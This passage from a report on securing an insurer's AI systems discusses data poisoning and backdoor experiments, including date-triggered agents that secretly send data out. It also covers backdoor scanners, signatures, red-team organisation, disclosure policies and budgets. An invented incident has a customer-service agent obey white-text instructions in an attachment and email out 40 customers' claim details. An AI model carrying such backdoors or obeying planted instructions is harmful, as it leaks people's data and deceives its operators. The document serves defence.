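These results are better evidence of how much poisoned text an attack needs than of the danger to a company like the insurer. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the text that a developer collects and past the developer's filters. The experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that makes a model a helpful assistant. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched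 the model's language to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The 2025 experiments therefore refute the idea that size alone protects a model, but they do not demonstrate a complete attack.

### When clean data makes the poison work

Adding clean data sometimes makes poisoned training data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael and kept only replies that were plain lists, so no German words remained. A fresh copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the normal model had written for users with other names or no name. This copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt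 mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Lists of numbers can pass on a habit because both models started from the same weights, and the first model's choice of numbers carries traces of its behaviour. Specialists call this subliminal learning. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, so the longer training did not cause the backdoor. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, also without clean ones, produced at most 4 per cent German.

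Clarke and colleagues think the explanation lies in what the model can tell apart. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together. Training links German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation, so the habit stays invisible. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. They express this in a formula for the share L of the habit that the model picks up:

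L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a measures how strongly training resists linking German to the task, and c measures the same resistance for the name. Resistance is much weaker for the task because the request fills most of the prompt, while the name is a single word. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. The researchers chose these values by hand, so the similarity between these results and the measured 0 and 72 per cent does not confirm the theory. The formula also does not explain why another small model, Gemma, learned the habit without any clean data once it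 had about 50,000 poisoned lists.

The effect also occurs with images. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". The classifier then misread 9.8 per cent of other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, it misread 60.5 per cent.

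The insurer's engineer has to test the final model, after the supplier's sample letters have been mixed with the insurer's own 20,000. NCSC-NZ and its partners advise organisations to quarantine and test outside data before bringing it into their systems, which is sensible against malware. But an engineer who trained a trial model on the sample letters alone might find nothing, and mixing in the insurer's letters could then create the backdoor. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for this to happen, and the insurer's letters would closely resemble the supplier's. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general questions and answers, the German disappeared.

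Nobody has reported such an attack outside a laboratory. Clarke and colleagues made the poison themselves and, apart from the image classifier, studied only two small models. When they removed the names from all the examples, the German disappeared in all nine settings. As a cheap precaution, the insurer could likewise remove names, layouts and tags that distinguish the supplier's letters from its own, although the researchers have not tested this as a defence.

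### Backdoors in finished weights

The user who posted the compressed copy of the letter-sorting model could have trained a backdoor into it first. The insurer would then download a model that passes its tests but misbehaves later, when a trigger appears. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that the trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt, and that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

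*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor of this type in an AI agent. The experimenters trained an open model on pairs of conversations. The two in each pair were identical except that the poisoned one had a 2026 date and ended with an extra action that sent data to an outsider. The user saw the same answer in both. A company that tested such an agent in 2025 would have found nothing. In 2026, its testers would have missed the theft if they had read only the answers, but they could have found it in a log of the agent's actions. A conventional firewall that allows connections only to approved addresses could also have blocked the transfer, even though it cannot detect the backdoor.

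Researchers are making progress on finding backdoors directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches a model for triggers without prior information about them or their effects. It flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and none of 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small enough that a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still get all 13 right about once in 18 tries. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

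The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives the tester clues to interpret instead of a verdict. One model's trigger was "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method pointed to similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Both methods also need someone who can run experiments on a model's weights, work unlike anything the insurer's security staff do for its website.

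### Which risks need new measures?

Justin Sherman, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked which of these problems existing security practice already covers. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) lists seven "data components": training data, testing data, models, model architectures (the layout through which data flows in a model), model weights, application programming interfaces (through which programs send requests to a model), and software development kits (ready-made code that app makers use to connect to a model). The last two are software that carries data to and from models.

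Sherman offers three ways to match a component with a control. The simplest is to ask whether the data is stored, moving or in use. Weights on a server are stored data, for which NIST's catalogue already prescribes encryption, offline copies and special hardware for the keys. The second is to start from the likely attacker and protect what that attacker wants. The third is to examine the supplier, as banks do with new customers. This resembles third-party risk management, the process most large companies already have for vetting and monitoring their suppliers.

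Most of these risks have a matching measure in ordinary data security, but Sherman identifies at least two that don't. If a developer collects text from the web, encryption and integrity checks reveal changes made after collection, but not whether someone poisoned the page beforehand. Ordinary data security also doesn't address backdoors, whether an attacker plants them through training data or a model's architecture. For both risks, Sherman recommends new research on filtering data and testing how models behave.

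The incidents of 2026 largely support this division. Ordinary controls could have stopped both the fake Privacy Filter and the LiteLLM attack. The Mir2k models fit it less well, because a chat template is neither weights nor architecture, and a company that worked through Sherman's list could overlook it. Sherman also leaves out AI agents for simplicity, although a backdoor can do much more through an agent. There are therefore at least two gaps. Closing them requires new procedures and skills, but a CISO could pay for both from the general security budget.

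The March 2026 guidance is broader, covering data, models, software, hardware and outside services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) worked with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States to revise and expand one of its earlier publications. The agencies tell organisations to assess AI suppliers as part of their wider security programme and to treat AI hardware like any other technology. Eight governments thus describe the work as an extension of general IT security, which favours an absorbed or embedded arrangement over a stand-alone one.

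NCSC-NZ and its partners agree with Sherman that poisoning needs special measures, and they list many, such as training several models on different portions of the data and investigating when their answers diverge. The agencies concede that this may be impractical where the risk is low, and it surely is impractical for a letter-sorting model. They do not rank the measures by how well they work, and they leave each organisation to choose among them. They also report that attackers are already poisoning training data, but do not name a victim. The well-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 described here all involved malicious code, so the insurer should secure its packages and downloads before it pays for a backdoor scanner.

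### Defences and what gets past them

The insurer's engineer would begin with provenance records, which show where each model and dataset came from, who changed it and when. This step alone might expose a problem with the letter-sorting model, because the compressed copy came from a stranger and the developer may offer one of its own. The name of the site is not enough to establish where a file came from. Sherman gives the example of a dataset on a university's website, which the university may have made or may only be hosting for others. Records also depend on what people enter, and nobody can name the author of every web page in a training set. According to NCSC-NZ, methods that would show every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

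The next step is the signature. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The engineer computes the hash of the downloaded file and uses the developer's public key to check whether it matches the signed one. If it does, the file is exactly the one that the holder of the secret key signed, and nobody has altered it on the sharing site or on the way to the insurer.

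But the check doesn't cover what the model learned. If the developer unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents and then signed the result, the signature is valid and the model still contains the backdoor. The agencies warn that verification does not account for changes made before publication. An attacker can also sign a malicious model with their own key, and the check will correctly show that the attacker signed it. Or the attacker can steal a legitimate publisher's credentials. In the LiteLLM case, comparing the fingerprints with those on PyPI would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers had published through the project's real account.

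PyPI recommends replacing long-lived publishing keys with short-lived ones tied to a project's normal release process, so that users can notice when a release has bypassed that process. LiteLLM has adopted this system, and its *Security Update* (2026) reports that the project has also separated the stages of its release process and published fingerprints of the versions it has checked. These changes make a stolen key less useful, but they don't test whether a release's contents are harmless.

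Safe file formats cost little, and the agencies advise using them wherever possible. They only make the weights file safe to load, though, and the model in it may still have a backdoor. Other files can also carry an attack. In the campaign that JFrog found, a settings file directed the loading program to the attacker's code, which ran if the user had allowed code from the repository. A setting that forbids such code can also fail. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in a popular Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository bypass the safeguard and run code on any machine that loaded it. The engineer should therefore open a new model first on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

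An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system, with their sources and versions. The insurer's list would name the original model, the compressed copy, the supplier's letters and the connecting package. If that package had been LiteLLM, the security team could have checked the list on 24 March and known within minutes whether it was running an affected version. NCSC-NZ and its partners want organisations to require such lists from suppliers and keep their own. However, a list records components without checking them, and an entry such as "public web text" can cover any number of poisoned pages. The list should also give a fingerprint for every file, including chat templates. Without one, a change like Mir2k's would not show up.

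Data filtering removes suspicious examples before training, and it can stop an attack without catching every one. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 failed, so a filter that caught three in five of the 250 would have left too few for the attack to succeed. Their documents would also have been easy to spot, since each contained hundreds of random tokens. But an attacker could respond by writing more documents or subtler ones. A content filter would also have found nothing to recognise in the number lists from which a model learned German.

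Behavioural tests come last, because only the finished model shows how all the parts work together. The engineer runs the model on typical and odd letters, compares the results with reliable reference answers, and repeats this after every update. The reference answers also need protection, because an attacker who alters them can hide a change in the model. Testers cannot try every possible trigger. They could catch a backdoor tied to the date by setting the computer's clock a year ahead, but they would probably miss one triggered by a name that appears in one letter out of 50,000.

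As with prompt injection, tight permissions limit the damage from an undetected backdoor. The letter-sorting model needs no internet access, no tools and no account in the payment system. Without these, a backdoored model could still put letters in the wrong pile, but it could not send them to anyone.

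## Does AI security need its own specialists, tests and incident procedures?

The insurer's security staff can deal with most attacks on its AI systems using tools they already have. A few jobs are new, such as testing the chatbot for prompt injection, watching what an agent does with valid permissions, and checking a downloaded model for a backdoor. Some people want a separate discipline for this work and others want existing security teams to take it on, though both groups agree about most of the technical facts.

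### Why some people want a separate discipline

One reason for AI security to have its own specialists is that few people have the skills it requires, such as those needed to look for a backdoor in a model's weights. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with AI. Of these, 82 per cent said they knew machine learning and 34.5 per cent security. Only 17.3 per cent knew both and also knew about attacks on machine learning. The share among everyone who worked with AI may have been lower, because the researchers recruited partly in an online community for a tool that tests models against attack.

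AI agents have probably widened the gap since then. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), typical developers and users lack the expertise to handle all the ways agents can now be attacked. Developers often rely on vague instructions in the prompt for security, or leave it to customers who cannot judge the risk.

Another reason is that security staff don't control the systems. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, listed six points at which someone could attack a model in use and said which profession should defend each. Network and IT security staff should defend the communication channel and the operating system, software developers the filtering of inputs, operations staff the sensors and other devices, and data scientists the model's structure. Data scientists and network staff should share the defence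 against attackers who probe a model and adjust their attacks. The insurer's CISO can order a change to the firewall but usually cannot order the data scientists to retrain a model. Gupta and Dasgupta wanted these professions to talk to each other more, but they did not ask for a new department. In 2021 they thought the threat did not yet justify much spending beyond standard security.

Testing a model also takes some statistics. Suppose a tester attacks the chatbot 200 times and every attack fails. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, because an attack with that rate fails 200 times in a row about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the tester would need about 3,000 failed attacks. Most website testers never need this calculation, and although they could learn it in an afternoon, it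 is much harder to choose 3,000 attacks like those a real attacker would try.

Finally, an AI system can go wrong without anyone breaking in. One person in the survey by Grosse and colleagues reported that employees who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Two others described image-recognition errors that sent self-driving vehicles along dangerous paths, and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Security teams usually look for an intruder, a stolen password or malicious code. In cases like these, a data scientist may be better placed than a security team to work out whether there was an attacker at all.

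Treating AI security as ordinary IT security can also make people overrate familiar measures, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). But the paper points out that researchers concentrate on securing models, while companies run systems in which the model is one part. A new discipline staffed from research laboratories could likewise focus too narrowly on models.

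### What practitioners have told researchers

The best-known early evidence is a Microsoft study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. The interviewees at each were the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who in small firms were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst said the main threats were fraudulent emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

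Because large companies had published the popular machine-learning libraries, many analysts assumed that the libraries had already been hardened against such attacks. Some organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the supplier to handle security. These assumptions reflect a lack of clear responsibility as much as a lack of skill, and an organisation could fix both by putting one informed person in charge.

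Kumar and colleagues also asked respondents which attack would hurt their organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning, six chose model theft, and none chose an attack on the supply chain or on the software the model depends on. The attackers in the LiteLLM and fake Privacy Filter cases of 2026 got in that way. A specialist unit that had planned around the 2020 answers would not have prepared for such attacks.

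These interviews took place before companies put chatbots and agents in front of customers, so they are now mainly of historical interest. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is more recent, but its evidence is weaker. It surveyed 12 professionals online, some of them recruited at a conference in March 2023. It reported that people with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. If that were right, it would be a reason not to leave AI security to data scientists.

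The finding is doubtful, however. According to the paper's appendix, the item used to measure concern was "Machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem." Agreeing with that sentence does not show worry about attacks. The researchers also ran six statistical tests, which raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. Under a common correction for this, only the link with education in privacy would remain significant. Kakkad and colleagues call the survey's evidence on industry practice exploratory.

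Their second study is more informative about skills. It gave 15 students, ten of them specialising in information security and two in AI, 15 minutes for each of two hacking exercises. In the easier one, they had to feed a model sentences until it classified products confidently, and 12 succeeded. In the harder one, they had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it would mistake one product for another. None succeeded, but only eight of the 15 thought 15 minutes was enough, so the other seven may have run out of time. Security training alone evidently did not make this attack easy, but the exercise does not show how long the students would have needed to learn it.

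The professionals disagreed about the remedy. One wanted companies to hire attackers to try to break their models, and another wanted AI teams to run joint exercises with security teams. Two thought basic security hygiene would prevent attacks.

The larger survey by Grosse and colleagues gives some support to the last group. Of the 139 respondents, 24 said someone had got around their AI systems. Only five described an attack specific to AI, counting the two vehicle cases that may have been accidents. Six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave too little detail to classify. Organisations had more defences if they had suffered an attack or expected one, but their size made no significant difference.

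Together, the surveys are decent evidence that few people know both fields. They do not show that a separate unit would produce more such people or use them better. Scarcity could even be an argument against a separate unit, because if the insurer can hire only two specialists, they may achieve more by working beside 20 security analysts and teaching them than by working apart.

### The argument for a single red team

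*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing case. It argues that AI red teaming, in which authorised testers imitate real attackers, should become a specialised branch of the testing that cybersecurity teams already do.

Their main argument is that attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through a model or through ordinary software. A team that tests only the insurer's model would miss an administrator's weak password, and a team that tests only the software would miss instructions hidden in an email. Both might miss an attack that uses the model and the software together, such as hidden text that makes the chatbot write a reply containing malicious code, which then runs in a claims handler's web browser. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Engineers can also build a secure system from insecure parts if they put suitable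 controls around them.

Sinha and colleagues support this with a count of 99 published papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and no cyber paper did. But none of the AI papers reported agreeing the terms of the test beforehand, scanning the system for weaknesses or breaking into the ordinary software. The count may reflect what people publish more than what they do, because companies often keep red teaming confidential, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on 22 interviews.

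AI testers could borrow some habits from cyber red teams. Before a test, cyber red teams agree rules of engagement with the organisation they will attack. For the insurer's chatbot, these would set out which systems the testers may touch, what kind of attacker to imitate, which customer data to leave alone, and who will see the results. The insurer would promise not to sue testers who keep to the rules, and the testers would promise to report what they find before publishing it. Cyber teams also have well-maintained toolkits, whereas most open tools for attacking models began as research code that nobody keeps up to date.

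Poor coordination can leave a known weakness unfixed. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

They accept that AI changes the work. Models fail in ways that nobody predicted, often for unclear reasons, and many of their weaknesses have no known fix. They reply that security teams have dealt with unfixable weaknesses before. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and neither does the insecure protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out and add further layers of defence. The comparison helps, but such flaws are exceptions in ordinary software, while prompt injection normally has no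 complete fix. The insurer's testers would therefore have to change how they write reports. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unfixable weakness as a class and recording each working attack within it as a separate flaw, which somebody can then block.

They also say that cyber red teaming absorbed the internet, cloud services and connected devices in turn. They give no figures on how well this went, so the precedent is plausible but not well tested.

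### What each side has to prove

Sinha and colleagues describe the view they reject. Its supporters hold that AI systems differ in kind from software. They want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI weaknesses, and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) with separate rules for AI. They also fear that making AI testing follow cybersecurity practice would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast.

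Supporters of a separate discipline for AI security have to show that shared arrangements would do damage, not just that AI security differs in kind from other security work. Hospitals and power stations also differ in kind, and one security firm can test both. Supporters could show, for example, that a disclosure centre used to patchable bugs turns away reports of an attack that works one time in 200, or that a security manager with no knowledge of models keeps cutting the wrong tests. These are claims about how organisations behave, and so far hardly anybody has collected evidence on them.

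The argument for merging also has a gap. Attackers take the easiest path, which is a good reason to test the whole system together, but it doesn't settle who should employ the testers. A stand-alone AI unit could commission a joint test with the CISO's staff. Sinha and colleagues' argument depends, too, on existing teams being able to hire or train people with AI skills, and the surveys suggest that such people are scarce. The easiest path may also go through the model. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites Microsoft's Security Response Center, which counts indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in a document or web page, among the most common techniques in real incidents. If the model is the easiest path, the same argument supports spending more on AI specialists.

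Gekker and colleagues take a position between the two. They write that AI security is "not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity", because it also covers matters such as what authority agents should have. But they want the field to adapt existing methods and to develop new ones "only where AI-specific risks genuinely demand them". They apply this approach to sharing information about attacks, suggesting a dedicated centre where AI companies could exchange reports, as banks and hospitals already do through their own centres. The proposed centre would extend the existing catalogues of attack methods and fit in with its members' current security operations.

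Their experts ranked standards for top-level AI red teaming second for cost-effectiveness and incident playbooks third. The red-teaming result warrants some caution because three authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and helped design the ranking. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check the recommendations for such influence.

A separate team can also be ignored. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming of generative AI, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. They found that resistance and inertia inside organisations made the testing less effective, and they recommend building it into the whole development process. Their interviewees mostly looked for harmful output rather than ways to steal data, so the findings apply only partly to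 security testing. Still, even if the insurer's separate team had a director, a budget and excellent testers, the claims department could launch the chatbot before reading their report.

### Do AI flaws need a separate reporting channel?

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI in their policies.

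Forty-six companies made some provision for reports of AI flaws. Twenty-nine of them, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI to their existing policy. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged reports and explained what they wanted. Five of these nine ran a dedicated channel for AI, and three kept a separate track within their general programme. The other eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, excluded AI problems from their reward programmes but accepted unpaid reports by other means, such as a form or an email address.

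Of 33 bug bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for an ordinary one.

Whether a policy accepts a report seems to depend on how it describes the flaw. When policies named the damage, they accepted reports in 91 per cent of cases, and always when the damage was access to another customer's data. When they named a technique, acceptance varied more. Ten policies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it. For jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules, three accepted reports and eight did not. Companies that excluded AI problems often said the model was behaving as expected or the report showed no real security impact. Others said nobody could reproduce the problem reliably,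 or they could not fix it directly.

Piao and colleagues see two views behind these policies. The first is that a leak of customer data is a flaw whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection, so the existing policy covers it. The second is that AI flaws need different handling because fixing one may require a data scientist to retrain a model rather than a programmer to change a line of code. Most companies have acted on the first view, even if all they did was leave their policies unchanged. Some large companies that handle many reports support the second. Others may follow as they gain experience, or companies that train models may just have problems that their customers lack.

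The study did not measure whether separate channels led to more reports or faster repairs, and it ends in August 2025. Companies' public policies also do not always reflect what they do in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a policy that did not mention AI, yet it had fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

The sample excludes companies that, like the insurer, merely install a chatbot. The insurer still needs to decide where a stranger should report that its chatbot leaks data. One security address would do if whoever reads the messages can recognise an AI flaw and knows when to forward it to the developer. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on somebody else's model forward reports in this way. A second address would add little if the same two people answered both.

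### One leak under three arrangements

None of these studies compared how differently organised companies handled a real incident, so this example is invented. The insurer has extended its chatbot into a customer-service agent that reads the documents attached to claims and answers by email. The IT department gave it the same access as a human claims handler, so it can open any claim file. On a Friday evening, somebody submits a repair estimate with an instruction to the agent in white text at the bottom. The agent follows the instruction, looking up 40 recent claims and including the customers' names, telephone numbers and injuries in its reply.

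If the insurer had limited the agent to the sender's own claim, as David C recommends, the 40 files would have been safe. Beyond that limit, security depends on who monitors the agent and who has the authority to intervene.

| | Absorbed | Embedded | Stand-alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Probably a customer, who complains to the claims department | The security team's duty analyst, through an alert that the specialists wrote | The AI unit, if it has someone on duty |
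| Who can switch the agent off | The duty analyst can cancel its account, but may hesitate to stop a service that another department runs | The duty analyst, under a rule agreed with the claims department | The unit's director can stop the agent, and the CISO's staff can cancel its account |
| Who investigates | Security analysts, with whatever help the developer gives | Specialists and analysts together | The unit examines the agent, and the CISO's staff examine email and network records |
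| Weakest hand-off | From the claims department to security | From the specialists to colleagues when they are off duty | Between the unit and the CISO's staff |

In the absorbed arrangement, the monitoring system records a valid account opening files it is allowed to open. Opening forty files in a minute would be odd for a person but not for an agent that handles thousands of messages a day. The first sign of trouble might come on Tuesday, when a customer asks the claims department how a stranger knew about her back injury. A clerk could easily record this as a complaint about a colleague, and security might not hear of it for days. The security staff would then cancel the account, look for a stolen password and find none. If they concluded that the software had made a mistake and switched the agent back on, it could read the same document and leak more files.

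Existing procedures would handle part of this incident well. Gekker and colleagues write that data leaks already fit established incident practice but manipulated inputs largely do not, and this incident involves both. The privacy officer would know how to inform the 40 customers, but nobody would be responsible for finding the sentence that caused the leak.

In the embedded arrangement, the two specialists have written an alert that compares the files an agent opens with the customer it is answering. The alert goes off when the agent opens the second file, and the analyst on duty sees it alongside all the other alerts. The agent may have finished before anyone reacts, but the insurer learns of the leak on Friday night instead of Tuesday. This arrangement depends on only two specialists, so the analyst needs written instructions for when both are away, explaining what the alert means, which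 account to cancel and which records to save.

The specialists need these records to reproduce the leak. Kumar and colleagues asked in 2020 what investigators should collect after an attack on a model, and listed possibilities including the model file, the queries, the training data and the logs. Here the team needs the document, the agent's standing instructions, the model version, the files the agent opened and the reply it sent. The specialists then give the document to a copy of the agent that can reach only made-up data. If the attack works 30 per cent of the time, an analyst who tries it once has a 70 per cent chance of missing it, and might clear the document. Trying it ten times reduces that chance to about 3 per cent.

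Even if a stand-alone unit had the best alert and the best test copy of the agent, its staff would see only what the agent read and did, while the CISO's staff would see where the email went and whether the same sender attacked anything else. The two groups could also interfere with each other. If the unit restarts the agent to stop the leak, it may erase the working memory that the CISO's staff wanted to examine. If the CISO's staff cancel the account without telling the unit, its engineers may mistake this for a technical fault and issue a new key. A joint on-call list and a single incident leader would prevent most of these problems, but somebody has to set them up before the incident.

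All three arrangements require deciding in advance what switching an agent off involves. Closing the chat page would not stop an agent that works through email. Cancelling the agent's account would stop it, but might also hold up urgent claims all weekend. In ransomware attacks, responders take infected machines off the network. Kumar and colleagues point out that isolating a machine learning model is harder, because other systems may depend on its output. Gekker and colleagues therefore want organisations to settle who has the authority to take such disruptive steps. The insurer could let the duty analyst cancel any agent's account without asking permission, and have a few claims handlers on call to take over the agent's work.

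The insurer may also need the developer's help, because the developer may hold logs that the insurer lacks. If the developer updates the model on Sunday, the insurer may never reproduce what happened on Friday. Internal reorganisation can't solve this, so the insurer needs a named contact at the developer and a contract that obliges the developer to keep old versions of the model for a time.

For a company with one or two agents, the embedded arrangement has the fewest hand-offs that can fail. The absorbed arrangement could come close if the insurer wrote a short procedure, logged what the agent reads and paid an outside specialist to be on call. A stand-alone unit makes more sense for a company that trains many models itself, because most of its investigations would stay inside the unit.

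### An earlier case: Microsoft in 2002

In the best-documented precedent, Microsoft paired security specialists with developers, which resembles the embedded arrangement. In July 2001 a computer worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software by exploiting an error in a single line of code. In January 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months so that the two groups could fix the known flaws together. According to Kumar and colleagues, this collaboration grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for finding flaws while programmers are still writing the code. By 2020, 122 organisations used some form of it.

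The number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91 per cent between the 2000 and 2005 versions of Microsoft's SQL Server database. Kumar and colleagues worked for Microsoft, and the figures compare different products from different years. The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. No one compared Microsoft with a company that had put its security experts in a separate unit, so the case shows that close collaboration can work, but not that it works better than separation.

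It is also easier to teach developers to avoid known coding errors than to stop prompt injection. Specialists who sat with the insurer's developers could still make sure the customer-service agent opened only the sender's file, much as Microsoft's experts taught programmers to check their code.

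## Does a separate budget lead to better spending?

If the insurer hires two AI specialists for its security team, it could pay for their salaries and tests from the general security budget or from a dedicated one. Surveys record what companies spend on AI and security, but they don't show whether companies with a dedicated budget suffer smaller losses. Arguments about which option is better therefore rely on economic models and on research into how companies divide money between other activities.

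### Reasons to set money aside

Urgent work on older systems tends to take money from work on newer ones. Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw in the insurer's email server in March, and the CISO pays for the repair with the money meant for the chatbot's test. This is sensible because nobody has attacked the chatbot yet. But if the same thing happened in June and October, the chatbot would go a year without a test.

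Companies that develop new products have a similar problem, because small improvements to existing products usually pay off sooner than inventions. Some divide the development budget into "strategic buckets", one for each type of project. *Using Portfolio Management to Boost Innovation*, a guide for managers, recommends this as a way to reserve resources for breakthroughs.

However, the email repair may have been worth more than the chatbot's test, and a strict rule would have blocked it. Chao and Kavadias (2008), in *A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio*, modelled how companies should fill such buckets. In their model, companies should favour radical projects when the factors behind a product's success are connected in many unknown ways, and small improvements when conditions are likely to change. AI security has both features, since safeguards interfere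 with one another unexpectedly and new models appear every few months, so the comparison gives no clear answer. The insurer could compromise by letting the CISO move the money as long as the finance chief receives a note naming the postponed test and its new date.

A dedicated budget also makes neglect visible, because a board that sees a budget line for AI security with no money in it will probably ask why. Chris Schueler, who runs the security services company Cyderes, told Alspach that he had spent three months asking every CISO he spoke to what extra money they had received to secure AI, and that none had received any. In a BCG survey of about 300 security leaders, only 23 per cent had applied monitoring or logging to AI agents, and fewer than 20 per cent had adopted detection of prompt injection. Those who had adopted more AI controls were far less likely to report serious harm from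 attacks on AI or from data leaking to AI tools. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may have both more controls and fewer incidents.

Executives may have a reason for the zero. Brickhouse, the CISO of GuidePoint, expects budgets to rise in 2027 because companies first want to know how they will use AI and whether it pays. A visible line is also easy to cut. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey of 750 IT decision-makers, commissioned by the security company Exabeam. The respondents named AI as both the main reason for raising security budgets and the first item they would cut. The insurer can also see its AI spending without a separate budget, by tagging AI items in the general budget and reporting the total. The tags would not protect the money in March, but the December total would show that nobody had spent it on AI.

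The third reason to separate the money is that spending could then grow with the use of AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a formula for the best amount to spend on defence, d:

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

Here α is the amount of AI a company deploys, λ reflects the damage from a breach, and θ is the capability of the AI. If λθ is 4, the company should spend one unit on defence for each unit of AI, and if λθ is 9, it should spend two. If λθ is 1 or less, it should spend nothing on AI-specific defence. A security budget based on last year's figure would be too small if the insurer went from one agent to 20.

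The formula makes defence spending proportional to α because it assumes that twice as much AI needs twice as much money for the same protection. Some costs do grow this way, such as testing each new agent. Others hardly grow. For example, a rule that limits agents' keys can cover 20 agents for little more than the cost of one. The insurer could also use a growth formula without a dedicated budget, by raising the general budget by a set amount whenever it launches an AI system.

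### What separation can cost

EXIN, which certifies IT professionals, warns that a separate function leads companies to build parallel teams, tools and governance, with gaps between the two programmes. It wants existing security teams to take on the new work, as Sinha and colleagues do for red teaming. EXIN is developing a certificate based on this view, so it has some interest in the outcome. It also treats prompt injection as an input validation problem, which is close to the comparison with SQL injection that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers dangerous.

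However, a company with a separate AI security budget risks buying the same tool twice. Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on products for securing AI will rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027. It expects large vendors to keep their lead in some of these products, such as AI gateways, which control the traffic between a company's software and its models. These vendors can add AI features to systems that customers already own. The insurer's AI security manager might buy a gateway in January and find in September that an existing supplier includes one. BCG found that most CISOs had already reduced the number of suppliers in 18 of 24 product categories, and a separate buyer could undo some of that work.

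But waiting for the existing supplier would leave the chatbot without the gateway until September. A one-year contract limits the waste, and the insurer can keep the separate budget while requiring the manager to ask current suppliers before buying from new ones.

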